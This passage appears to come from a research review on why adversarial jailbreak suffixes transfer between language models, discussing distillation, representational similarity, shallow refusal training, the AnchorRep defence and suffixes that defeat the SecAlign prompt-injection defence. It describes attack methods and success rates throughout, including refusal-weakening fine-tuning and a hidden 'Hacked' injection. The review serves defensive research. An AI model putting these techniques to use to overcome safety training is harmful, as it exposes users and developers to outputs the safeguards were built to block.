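| Numbered points, text | 87.0 | 67.8 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Poem, embeddings | 96.4 | 3.8 | 94.4 | 89.0 |
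| Numbered points, embeddings | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

The Llama 2 results are the most informative. The two text suffixes changed the style of harmless answers almost equally often, but only the one for numbered points overcame refusals. Llama 3 showed the same contrast with embeddings, with success rates of 5.4% for poems and 93.6% for numbered points. A suffix can therefore break safety training even though the search never used a harmful request, and some styles do this far more than others. The Mistral results are less informative because Zhao and colleagues regard its safety training as weak and the table has no success rate for it without a suffix.

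Zhao and colleagues also worked in the other direction, searching for suffixes using harmful requests and answers and then adding them to harmless requests. One suffix made the model answer in the style of a program in the programming language BASIC, and another made it repeat itself. A text suffix that succeeded on 77.8% of harmful requests to Llama 2 also produced bullet points in 78.6% of harmless answers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the search tends to find suffixes that produce lists because many harmful requests ask for step-by-step instructions. They identified these styles by reading the replies, and could not recognize a style for some suffixes.

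Zhao and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the output that people can easily recognize, such as a numbered list, whereas in Ilyas and colleagues' work on images it means a measurement of the input that predicts the correct label. Zhao and colleagues state in their limitations that they focus on robust, human-identifiable features and that non-robust ones may also exist. Their experiments therefore do not test whether suffixes exploit non-robust features.

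Their "transferability" is also universality in the sense used here. A fine-tuning experiment is the closest they come to evidence about different models. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models. After training on 1,000 harmless answers in numbered points, GPT-4o answered 72.7% of harmful requests, compared with 4.9% after training on poems and 0.5% after training on a random set of harmless answers.

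Numbered answers thus seem to be linked to weakened refusal in models from Meta and OpenAI. If many models share this weakness, a suffix that any model treats as a request for a list might transfer. Testing this would require trying the numbered-points suffix from Llama 2 on other models and comparing it with a plain request for a numbered list.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports a closer parallel to the relabelling experiment. The researchers searched for strings that look garbled to people but have the same effect on a model as a normal instruction. They replaced the instructions in LIMA, a small, high-quality fine-tuning dataset, with garbled equivalents and trained three models on the result. These models won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of comparisons against models trained on the original instructions, where 50% would mean equal quality.

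As in the image experiment, networks trained on inputs that made no sense to people did well on normal ones. The parallel is incomplete because the answers were still in ordinary language, and a pretrained model may learn much of how to behave as an assistant from the answers alone. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by relabelling the images with a fixed rule.

The study also examined how models interpret the garbled instructions and concluded that they filter out irrelevant tokens and infer a meaning from the rest. Features that models interpret this way are much more like badly written sentences than invisible patterns of pixels.

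### Readable fragments

The garbled instructions lend some support to the idea that models simply read suffixes as meaningful text. So does the fragment that Zou and colleagues could interpret as a request to begin with "Sure", because their search started from an arbitrary string and followed noisy gradients, and nothing steered it towards English. Image perturbations normally contain nothing that people can interpret in this way.

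A readable instruction would explain why a suffix transfers, because words keep their meaning when a different tokenizer splits them, and any model trained on English can understand them. It would also explain transfer where there is no refusal to overcome. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested 100 largely unintelligible prompts on a range of open and closed models. Each prompt had been optimized on Vicuna to have the same effect as a normal prompt, and GPT-4 rated how well each reply answered the original prompt. On every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the prompts got the top rating. But each search had started from text written by GPT-4, so some revealing words from that text may have survived.

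Research on other machine-made prompts also links readability to transfer. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina et al., 2024) found that the prompts that transferred best contained more English words than the others and were less sensitive to token order. The meaning of an English sentence depends heavily on word order, so the target models may have been responding more to a few keywords than to an ordinary instruction.

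This explanation has a serious problem when applied to refusal. If a suffix worked because the model read it as a request to start its reply with "Sure", a clear version of that request should work at least as well. The clear version that Zou and colleagues tried as a baseline never worked on Claude-1 or PaLM-2 and seldom worked on GPT-3.5, while the best single suffixes succeeded on more than a third of requests to each model. Something in the suffixes besides their most readable message must have contributed.

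The explanation could still hold if safety training teaches models to resist such an instruction when it is plain but not when it is garbled. Readability would then be only part of the cause, because the garbling would also be needed. The clear baseline also expresses only one possible meaning of a suffix, which might suggest others, such as a change of format.

The model that was better at following instructions was not always more vulnerable. When Zou and colleagues joined their three suffixes into one, the attack succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 but less often on GPT-4. GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the long suffix and responded with a request for clarification. It was evidently treating the suffix as meaningful text, which protected it from the attack in those cases.

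Successful suffixes can also do more than produce the opening they were optimized for. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on VLMs, some produced harmful and helpful answers that did not resemble the target reply. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a general override of the model's instructions, but the answers are equally consistent with the suffix being a readable message that means something broader than "begin with Sure".

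A direct test would take suffixes that all work on the source model and compare how well they transfer at different levels of readability. It would also reword the readable ones while keeping their meaning. If the reworded suffixes still worked, their meaning would account for most of their effect, whereas failure would suggest that the exact tokens matter for some other reason. Rakotonirina and colleagues' comparison resembles the first half of this test, but their prompts did not have to overcome refusals.

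### Shared pre-training data

The most direct test of the shared-data explanation would vary the pre-training data while holding post-training fixed, but no published experiment appears to do this. Such an experiment would train several models of one design from scratch, some on the same text with different random starting values and others on text that overlaps as little as possible. All the models would then get identical safety training. If suffixes transferred much better between models trained on the same text, the shared data would be the likely cause. Equal transfer across all pairs would favour safety training or readable instructions as the explanation.

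Testing the image explanations on language models would be expensive, because the models must be capable enough to answer harmful requests and to refuse them. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, since models trained on any two large collections of English text learn the same words. Researchers would also have to control for how readable the suffixes were, to separate the effect of hidden patterns from that of ordinary meaning.

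Indirect evidence suggests that broadly overlapping training data is not enough for reliable transfer. Qwen, GPT-5 and Claude presumably all learned from much of the same public web, but Hofer and colleagues conclude that the injection strings they found on a small Qwen model are largely specific to the Qwen family. The same may not hold for suffixes that target refusal.

In *Snare*, almost no suffix transferred between an original model and its patched copy in either direction, even though both had the same pre-training. But the patch was a defence designed to interfere with suffix searches, so ordinary post-training may have a much smaller effect.

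Transfer from GPT-2 to GPT-3 shows that pre-training can give two models some of the same weaknesses before either is trained to refuse, though both models came from OpenAI. Nobody has shown whether transfer requires overlapping training data, since nearly all widely used chat models were trained on the public web.

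## Model similarity, distillation and common ancestry

Lineage is easier to test than shared pre-training data. Researchers can't easily vary what a language model learned in pre-training, but they can train one model on another's answers and check whether suffixes then transfer better between the two. Zou and colleagues also suggested that lineage explains why suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5, since Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

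### Suffixes from students of closed models

The 2023 results only partly fit this conjecture. The better of the two Vicuna suffixes worked far more often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than on Claude-1, as expected if descent from an OpenAI model mattered. But it worked almost as often on Google's PaLM-2, which had no known role in Vicuna's training, although PaLM-2 had eight chances to comply with each request.

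The *Snare* results are worse for the conjecture. If training on ChatGPT outputs made Vicuna a good stand-in for GPT-3.5, Vicuna should have been the best of the three source models for attacking GPT-3.5, but its suffixes worked less often than those from Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3-8B. A patch by OpenAI against the well-known 2023 suffixes could explain this, if it also blocked new suffixes from Vicuna more than those from the other models.

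Zou and colleagues also found that suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average transfer to closed models. This average is weak evidence for lineage, though it is often cited as support, because it could just mean that suffixes from these models work well on any target. If lineage explains the transfer, the suffixes should work especially well on Claude. For example, suffixes from one source might succeed on 10% of requests to Claude and 40% of requests to each of two other models, while suffixes from a second source succeed on 30% of requests to Claude and 20% to each of the others. The first source has the higher average (30%, against 23%), but the second better fits what lineage predicts for a model trained on Claude's outputs.

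A better test would fine-tune two copies of one open model, one on Claude's answers and the other on GPT's answers to the same questions, then optimize suffixes against each student and test them on both teachers. If lineage matters, each student's suffixes should work best on its own teacher. If one teacher's answers were just better training data, the effect would show up on both teachers.

### Measuring how alike two models are

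Angell and colleagues treat distillation as one way to make two models represent the same text similarly. They can't directly compare activations from two models, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions and arrange the same information differently, so they compare which prompts have similar activations within each model.

They give both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and record each model's activation for the last token, at a layer four fifths of the way through. For every prompt, they then find the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. This gives each model a set of links, $G$, from each prompt to its nearest neighbours. The mutual nearest-neighbour similarity of models $A$ and $B$ is the number of links that both have, divided by the number that at least one has:

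$$m(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

Here is an example with five prompts and one neighbour each.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Poem about the sea |
| Python loop | Sorting a list | Sorting a list |
| Sorting a list | Python loop | Python loop |
| Poem about the sea | Bread recipe | Cake recipe |

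The models agree on three links. Each has five, so there are seven different links in all, and the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

With more neighbours, the score is easier to interpret as the number that the two models have in common. If they agree on an average of $c$ out of $k$ neighbours per prompt, then

$$m=\frac{c}{2k-c}$$

With $k=100$, a similarity of 0.28 means that the models share about 44 of their 100 neighbours, and 0.42 means about 59. If each model's neighbours were drawn at random from 10,000 prompts, two models would share about one, for a similarity of 0.005.

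Angell and colleagues used only harmless prompts so that the score would not depend on how the models refuse. They chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

### Similarity and transfer among twenty models

The observational part of the study covers 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The 10,329 inputs came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that applies 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how well an input's strength on one model predicted its success on the other.

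They measure prediction by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random input that failed on the target. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Suppose four inputs have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the source, and the first and third succeed on the target. The success was stronger on the source in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure (all except 0.3 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75.

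No highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. High similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for good prediction. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter and nearly linear among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The study's 380 model pairs amount to only 190 distinct pairs, because similarity is the same in both directions and the researchers averaged the AUROC over the two directions. The subset of large models has three Llamas, two Qwens and a Gemma, which make 15 pairs.

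Similarity is also confounded with family membership. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) pointed out that pairs from different families had lower similarity, and that models in the same family may have learned from the same data or from one another. The finding about highly similar pairs therefore probably largely reflects pairs within a family, which also tend to have had much the same safety training. Angell acknowledged that similarity might be a proxy for something else.

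A high AUROC doesn't mean that many attacks transfer, because it depends only on how the source ranks the inputs. It can be the same whether 1% or half of the inputs succeed against the target. Mixing 33 kinds of jailbreak can also raise the AUROC for every pair of models. If some kinds work on most models and others on hardly any, any model's scores will help predict any other's. This could be why some dissimilar pairs had high values.

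The final version of Angell, Brinkmann and He's *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) reports that jailbreaks based on a persona transferred far more often than those that disguise the request with a cipher. The researchers conclude that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. But a cipher can also fail because the target can't decode it. In a talk, Angell described a model that gave a harmless and useless answer to a request with its vowels removed because it had only partly understood the request. The judge would count that answer as a failed jailbreak even if the attack had overcome the model's refusal.

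Only two of the 33 kinds are GCG suffixes. Both came ready-made with the benchmark, and none of the 20 models was a source for them in the usual sense. They make up 626 of the 10,329 inputs (6%), so the overall relationship could look much the same however the suffixes behaved. Angell said in the talk that suffixes of this type no longer work well on most current models.

### Distilling the target into the source

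The second part of the study is more relevant to suffixes because it includes new GCG searches and changes how similar the models are. Angell and colleagues gave a teacher model only harmless requests, then fine-tuned a student model from one family on the teacher's answers. The training data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, since training on harmless answers alone can undo a model's safety training.

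They did this for three pairs: Llama 3.1-8B as the teacher of Qwen 2.5-7B, Qwen 2.5-7B as the teacher of Llama 3.2-3B, and Gemma 2-27B as the teacher of Qwen 2.5-14B. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the Gemma pair and by between 0.10 and 0.12 in the other two. Most of the rise came early in training. These are large changes for this measure, since few pairs in the observational part had a similarity above 0.5.

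Transfer from student to teacher increased for all three pairs, both for the 10,329 ready-made inputs and for GCG suffixes optimized on the student. For the suffixes, Angell described the gain as marginal for the smallest pair, almost 50% for the middle pair and higher for the largest. These are relative gains, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 10% to 15%.

The two results mean different things. The researchers measured transfer by taking the inputs that were strong on the student and averaging their success on the teacher. Distillation changed neither the ready-made inputs nor the teacher, so the teacher would respond to each input as before. The whole increase must therefore come from a change in which inputs were strong on the student.

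A jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character called AIM illustrates how this can happen. It worked very well on Qwen 2.5-7B but poorly on Llama 3.1-8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse the AIM prompts too. Suppose 1,000 inputs are strong on Qwen at the start, of which 200 work on Llama and 300 are AIM prompts that Llama refuses. Transfer is then 20%. If Qwen learns to refuse the AIM prompts, they no longer count as strong, and transfer rises to 200 out of 700, or 29%, although Llama is no easier to break.

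This is still evidence that similarity is linked to transfer, because the student has become a better predictor of the teacher's weaknesses. But it doesn't show that an attacker gains any new way to attack the teacher. The GCG result is stronger evidence of that, because the researchers ran the search on the student both before and after distillation. The two searches produced different suffixes, and those from the distilled student worked better on the teacher.

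To test whether distillation within a family has the same effect, Angell and colleagues also distilled a Llama model with 8 billion parameters into one with 3 billion, but similarity barely changed. They suggest that the smaller model's capacity limits how similar the two can become, and note that small models often learn from larger relatives or from the same data. This control shows that further training does not automatically raise similarity, but it doesn't rule out that the training improved transfer for some other reason.

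That would require testing the distilled student's suffixes on models other than its teacher. If they also worked better on unrelated models, distillation would have made the student a better source in general, a possibility that the 2023 average for Claude's students left open. Another useful control would be to fine-tune the student on its own harmless answers and the same refusals. At the talk, an audience member asked whether the distilled Qwen had learned its robustness from Llama or had simply become more robust through fine-tuning. Angell replied that there was not enough evidence to tell. The added refusals might have been enough to teach Qwen to resist AIM, the only jailbreak for which he reported this effect. In another experiment, a student of Llama2-Chat did not inherit its teacher's robustness.

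Three pairs are also too few to show why the gains differed. The pair with the largest models gained the most, but it was also the only pair with a Gemma teacher and the one whose similarity rose most. Angell thought the student's size probably mattered more than the teacher's, but the two increased together. The researchers used one training setup and one variant of GCG, and acknowledged that this kind of attack may transfer more easily than others.

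The distillation results support part of the 2023 conjecture. Vicuna could have learned ChatGPT's safety behaviour directly from its refusals, but Angell and colleagues trained their students without any teacher responses to harmful requests, and suffixes still transferred better. Training on ordinary answers evidently passes on something that helps suffixes transfer. It could be the way the teacher represents text, as the researchers believe, or something simpler, such as how it usually opens and formats a reply.

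### Descent through copied parameters

A model fine-tuned from an existing one can also inherit weaknesses through its parameters. Some of the clearest cases of transfer involve models related in this way, such as Gupta and colleagues' versions of one Llama 3 model, or Vicuna and Guanaco, which both derive from LLaMA.

Vicuna and Guanaco are siblings, so transfer between them does not show that suffixes transfer from a parent model to its descendants. A pretrained base model can't serve as the parent in a test of this, because it has no refusals for a suffix to overcome. The natural test is to find suffixes on a released chat model and try them on versions that others have fine-tuned from it. But any further fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so suffixes from any source might work on a descendant. Researchers would therefore have to compare the parent's suffixes with equally strong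 ones from an unrelated model. Inheritance would be a likely explanation if the parent's suffixes worked better, but equal success would show only that the descendant was easy to break.

Fine-tuning can also remove a weakness while leaving most of the model unchanged. An audience member at Angell's talk gave the hypothetical example of a Llama model before and after it learns to refuse. The two versions would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond to harmful ones completely differently. Angell accepted that such counterexamples exist, but argued that harmless prompts are a weak test of similarity for this purpose, which makes it more notable that similarity measured on them correlates with transfer. All 20 models in the study had gone through safety training, so no pair matched this example.

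### Pushing a model's representations away from others

If similar representations cause transfer, then making a model's representations less similar to other models' should prevent it. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) based a defence on this idea in *AnchorRep*. They first tested whether GCG suffix transfer was related to similarity, which they measured in four ways. The main measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another. It is 1 if the arrangements match and 0 if they have nothing in common.

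The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the transfer rate, calculated separately for pairs from the same family and from different families. A value of 1 would mean that more similar pairs always had higher transfer rates, and −1 that they always had lower ones.

| Measure of similarity | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA on harmful prompts | 0.91 | −0.34 |
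| Variance explained | 0.72 | −0.51 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.74 | −0.69 |
| Distance ratio | 0.57 | −0.30 |

Within families, transfer increased with similarity, and Wertheizer and colleagues take this as a sign that shared representations are the underlying cause. Between families, the relationship was reversed for all four measures. This is a serious problem for the idea that similarity alone drives transfer, especially since transfer between families is harder to explain.

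One possible reason for the reversal is that transfer rates depend on how easily the target breaks. If a few weak models happened to have unusual representations, suffixes from any source would work on them, and low similarity would appear to go with high transfer. AUROC is less sensitive to this than a success rate is, so the negative correlations need not contradict Angell and colleagues' results. The within-family correlations also have an alternative explanation, because two versions of a model that share more parameters or training data will tend to be more similar and to have more weaknesses in common, even if the similarity doesn't cause the common weaknesses. Both sets of correlations come from about a dozen models, after the researchers excluded outliers.

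The defence adds a small set of trainable parameters to a model. Training lowers the CKA between the model's representations of harmful prompts and those of a fixed second model, called the anchor. The training used 30 harmful prompts and no adversarial suffixes. Wertheizer and colleagues tested five defended models against 100 suffixes from each of 19 other models.

Transfer fell to 1.1% or less on all five models and to zero on two of them. The largest drop was on Mistral-7B, from 36% to 1.1%. On requests from HarmBench, another benchmark, the average over the five models fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. This drop was smaller partly because the suffixes had seldom worked on the undefended models.

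These results don't show that the models resisted because their representations had diverged from those of the source models. The training loss also includes a term that pushes the model's representations of harmful prompts towards its refusal direction and, for models that refuse weakly, a term that trains it on example refusals. Either could make a model harder to break with attacks from any source model.

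Direct attacks on the defended models suggest that such general hardening did occur. If the defence had only separated a model from others, a new search on the defended model should have succeeded as often as before. The researchers tried five kinds of attack on each of the five models, and success fell in 21 of the 25 combinations and rose in none. But TAP still worked on 42% of requests to Llama 3, down from 50%, and attacks on the embeddings still worked on 40% to 88% of requests to the two largest models.

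Wertheizer and colleagues argue that all this fits their explanation, because the defence removes a structure that many attacks exploit, including attacks on the model itself. They report that lowering CKA alone can bring the success rate close to zero. But at the strength needed for full protection, it also damages the model's answers to harmless requests, and a model that produces garbled text can't give a useful harmful answer even if it doesn't refuse. They also report that removing any of the components upset the balance between safety and usable answers. So the repulsion seems to help, but not necessarily by increasing the distance from the source of the attack.

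A more specific test would compare suffixes from different source models. If training pushes a model away from Llama 3, suffixes from Llama 3 and its closest relatives should lose more of their effect than suffixes from models that do not resemble Llama 3. This difference is hard to see when nearly every success rate is close to zero, but a weaker version of the defence might leave enough successful attacks to compare.

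The defence is also relevant to how Angell and colleagues measured similarity. For one pair of models, training lowered the CKA on harmful prompts by 0.63 but changed it by only 0.01 on harmless ones, so a measure based on harmless prompts would barely change. Two models can apparently remain similar on ordinary text while suffixes stop transferring between them, much as in the audience member's example of a model before and after refusal training.

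### Why transfer can be stronger in one direction

Similarity is symmetric, so it can't by itself explain why transfer between two models is different in each direction, as Ball and colleagues found with Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, so their main comparison can't show such differences.

The most striking example of one-way transfer comes from a prompt injection competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to get AI agents to carry out harmful actions and conceal them from the user. Success rates across the 13 models ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers then tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and on two models that had not been in the competition.

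The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On more vulnerable models, 25% to 64% of them worked. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that can overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often use simpler strategies.

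Part of this pattern is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that researchers try the same set of attacks on two models, and that $n_A$ attacks work on model A, $n_B$ on model B and $n_{AB}$ on both. The rates of transfer in the two directions are

$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{n_{AB}}{n_A},\qquad T_{B\to A}=\frac{n_{AB}}{n_B},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{T_{A\to B}}{T_{B\to A}}=\frac{n_B}{n_A}$$

If 10 attacks work on a robust model, 80 work on a vulnerable one and 8 work on both, then 80% of the attacks that break the robust model transfer to the vulnerable one, and 10% transfer the other way. Transfer is higher towards the model that is easier to break, regardless of how similar the two models are.

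In the competition's second round of testing, 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks (about 67) worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% (about 1,420) worked on Qwen3 VL. Even if every attack that worked on Opus also worked on Qwen, they would make up less than 5% of the attacks that worked on Qwen. The near-absence of transfer from Qwen to Opus therefore reflects Opus's robustness more than the relationship between the two models.

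The high rates in the other direction need a similar check. Suppose the set in the example with 10 and 80 successes contains 100 attacks. Since 80% of them break the vulnerable model, the expected transfer rate would be 80% even if success on one model were unrelated to success on the other. The attacks that broke Opus transferred more often than this kind of baseline predicts. At least 44% of them also broke Gemini 3 Pro, compared with only 16% of all the attacks.

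These attacks may have been stronger in general, but they may also have come from easier scenarios. In the main rounds, participants broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, while they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. The scenarios in which participants broke Opus were probably easier to attack on every model. Comparing attacks from different models within the same scenario would separate the two explanations.

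Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that the way people competed could also have inflated transfer. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so some of the attacks that broke Opus may have begun as successful attacks on weaker models. The attacks were also not independent, because the organizers found that one participant had written 63 successful attacks using almost the same template. Those attacks worked on nine models in 21 scenarios.

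Results from human-written injections may not carry over to adversarial suffixes. A person writing in ordinary language can't fit an attack to one model's parameters, as GCG can, and an injection doesn't have to overcome a refusal in the same way. *Snare* still reports a similar pattern for suffixes. Those from Llama-3-8B, the hardest source to break, transferred best on average. Only the stronger suffixes may succeed on a robust source, but this advantage disappears if the search fails, as it often did on the most robust models in Meade and colleagues' experiments.

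## Comparisons of models with different safety training

A suffix works by overturning a refusal, so transfer may result from how models are taught to refuse. Because developers use similar examples and methods, their models learn to refuse in response to similar cues, and the refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the reply. A suffix that hides those cues or changes those words can then work on several models, even if they were trained on different web text.

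The first step is plausible but hard to check because companies seldom publish their safety data. The overlap is sometimes obvious among open models, such as Vicuna and Koala, which both learned to refuse by imitating the replies of larger chat models.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence for the second step in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained models with the base models from which developers had made them. They gave both models a harmful request $x$ and the first tokens of a harmful answer, $y_{<k}$, and measured how much the predictions for the next token differed:

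$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\;\|\;p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a base model and its safety-trained version is zero if both give every token the same probability. It was much larger for the first few tokens of the answer than for later ones, so safety training had mostly changed how replies begin. Qi and colleagues also found that a base model would usually continue a refusal if given its first few words.

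If a model's safety depends on its opening words, a suffix needs to change only those words. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 1% of the time, and 90% of those replies go on to answer the request. The chance of a harmful answer by this route is 0.9%. A suffix that raises the chance of "Sure" to 60% raises this to 54%, even if it has no effect on the rest of the reply.

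This explains why GCG can succeed by targeting only the opening, but it doesn't explain transfer, because a string that makes "Sure" likely in one model may not do so in another. For transfer, the models must also detect harmful requests in similar ways, perhaps through an internal signal such as the refusal direction (the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests). Shallow refusals alone don't make a model an easy target. Qi and colleagues found them in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resisted suffixes from every other model in the tests by Meade and colleagues.

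### Fine-tuning compared with preference optimization

To see whether the method of safety training matters, Meade and colleagues compared two preference-optimized models, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, with five trained to refuse by supervised fine-tuning alone. Vicuna and Koala already existed, and the researchers made the other three from the base version of Llama2-7B. They trained Saferpaca on an ordinary instruction dataset with a few hundred examples of safe replies added, and SelfAlign on examples that a base model had generated by following a short list of human guidelines. They trained the last model on Llama2-7B-Chat's replies to prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

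They first gave each model harmful requests from five benchmarks without any suffix, with Llama-Guard as the judge.

| Model | How it learned to refuse | Harmful replies without a suffix, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Preference optimization | 0.00 |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference optimization | 1.02 |
| Student of Llama2-7B-Chat | Imitating Llama2-7B-Chat | 0.20 |
| Saferpaca-7B | A few hundred safe replies | 2.10 |
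| SelfAlign-7B | Examples written by a base model | 4.81 |
| Vicuna-7B | Imitating a larger chat model | 12.02 |
| Koala-7B | Imitating larger chat models | 20.41 |

By this measure, several of the fine-tuned models look about as safe as the preference-optimized ones. However, after 100 steps of GCG on each model, the mean ΔASR was still zero on both Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β but had reached at least 40 points on the student, Saferpaca, SelfAlign and Vicuna.

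The gap narrowed with longer searches but didn't close. The final suffixes had an average ΔASR of 29.3 points on Llama2-7B-Chat and 32.0 on Starling-7B-β, compared with 65.3 on Vicuna. Koala's average of 40.0 is closer to those of the preference-optimized models, partly because Koala answered 32% of the AdvBench requests without a suffix, which left less room for an increase.

The fine-tuned models were also more vulnerable to suffixes optimized on other models. For each target, Meade and colleagues picked the most successful of their 21 sources, excluding the target itself. Even the best source had almost no effect on Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, while suffixes transferred easily to Koala and Saferpaca. Suffixes optimized jointly on the two Starling models had a ΔASR of 38.7 points on Koala, and those optimized jointly on the two Gemma models had a ΔASR of 32.0 points on Vicuna. Picking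 the best source exaggerates how much a typical suffix transfers, but it doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because it was done for both.

### A student without its teacher's robustness

A student model trained to copy a teacher's refusals did not become as robust as the teacher. The student and Llama2-7B-Chat started from the same base model, so a difference in pre-training can't explain why the student broke so much faster. The student also refused nearly all plain harmful requests, giving harmful replies to 1% of the requests in one benchmark and to none in the other four.

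This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding that suffixes optimized on a student model work better on its teacher after distillation. A student might learn to represent text as its teacher does and still lack whatever makes the teacher's refusals hard to overturn. But a student whose refusals are easy to overturn may be a poor choice for finding suffixes, because the search can reach a low loss with a string too weak to affect the teacher.

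The student may have been close to complying even though it rarely gave harmful replies. Meade and colleagues had each model choose its most likely token at every step. Under that rule, a model that gives refusal a probability of 0.6 refuses every time, just like one that gives it 0.999. If a suffix multiplied the odds of compliance by ten, the first model's chance of complying would rise from 40% to 87%, so it would now comply every time. The second model's chance would rise from 0.1% to about 1%, so it would still refuse. The student may have learned to favor the same response as its teacher, but with a lower probability.

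Measuring those probabilities directly would test this explanation. If the student were as confident as its teacher, the difference would have to come from how each model responds to unusual text. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations exposes a model to little such text, whereas Meta's safety training for Llama 2 included attacks by people trying to make the model misbehave.

### Does the training method make the difference?

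The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference optimization, because the models differ in many other ways. Vicuna and Koala derive from the original LLaMA, Starling from a Mistral model, and the other four from Llama 2. The amount of safety data also varies. Saferpaca used a few hundred examples, far fewer than Meta used for Llama 2. The developers may also have made other choices that matter more than the training method.

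Weak refusals alone could make any attack appear to transfer. Suffixes optimized on Llama2-13B-Chat barely worked on that model but had an average ΔASR of 20 points on Koala. A more likely explanation than the transfer of a successful attack is that Koala was already close to answering many requests, and a wide range of strange strings could make it do so. ΔASR subtracts the requests that Koala answered without a suffix, but it doesn't account for how close Koala was to answering the rest. A baseline of random strings of the same length would help to distinguish a transferred attack from the effect of adding any strange string.

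Vicuna-7B was vulnerable to suffixes from some models but not others. Although it gave more harmful replies without a suffix than most of the models, suffixes from Koala, the Llama 2 chat models and even Vicuna-13B had no effect on it. Suffixes from Starling-7B-β had a ΔASR of 28 points, so the particular suffix or its source must have mattered.

Meade and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They trained one version of a small model (1.3 billion parameters) by supervised fine-tuning and another by direct preference optimization (DPO), using the same data for both. Without a suffix, the DPO version gave fewer harmful replies (2.76% compared with 8.26%), but GCG broke both versions equally fast. The researchers concluded that data and scale may matter as well as the training method.

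Starling-7B-α is another exception. Its developers made it by applying preference optimization to OpenChat-3.5, but suffixes optimized on OpenChat had a ΔASR of 54.7 points on it, slightly more than the 53.3 on OpenChat itself. The same suffixes had no effect on Starling-7B-β, a later model from the same developers. Preference optimization therefore doesn't reliably remove a weakness already present in the original model.

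These results are good evidence that a target's safety training affects how easily it breaks, but they don't show that similar training gives models the same weaknesses. Suffixes barely transferred between Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, even though their makers used the same recipe for both. Each model was easy to break with its own suffixes, which had an average ΔASR of 65.3 points on the 7B model and 41.3 on the 13B. Suffixes from the 7B model had a ΔASR of only 2.7 points on the 13B, and those from the 13B model had a ΔASR of 0 on the 7B.

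Suffixes transferred no better between models that had all gone through preference optimization. Suffixes optimized on Gemma-7B raised the attack success rate by 44 points on Gemma-7B but did not change it on either Llama 2 chat model. Stronger searches have since produced some transfer to Llama 2, but models trained with the same method do not necessarily share a weakness that an ordinary GCG search will find.

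### The same defence on different models

Researchers are more likely to find a common weakness when the post-training is more specific. SecAlign defends against prompt injection by using preference optimization to teach a model to follow its user's instruction and ignore instructions in a document. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, searched for suffixes that would overcome this defence. They hid in the document an instruction to print "Hacked", followed by a suffix. An attack succeeded if the model's reply began with that word.

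In one study, researchers trained Llama-3-8B with SecAlign and searched for a single suffix that would work on many prompts. Ordinary GCG failed completely, even with a longer run. A search that also used saved copies of the model from earlier stages of its defence training found a suffix that succeeded on 75.3% of new prompts. The model's developer would have these copies, but an outside attacker normally wouldn't.

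Yang and colleagues next tried the suffix on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model based on Llama 3.1-8B and trained with an updated version of the defence. It succeeded 63.9% of the time, with no further search on that model. The suffixes from ordinary GCG, which had already failed on the source model, never succeeded. If the researchers had tried only those suffixes, they would have missed a weakness that the two models share.

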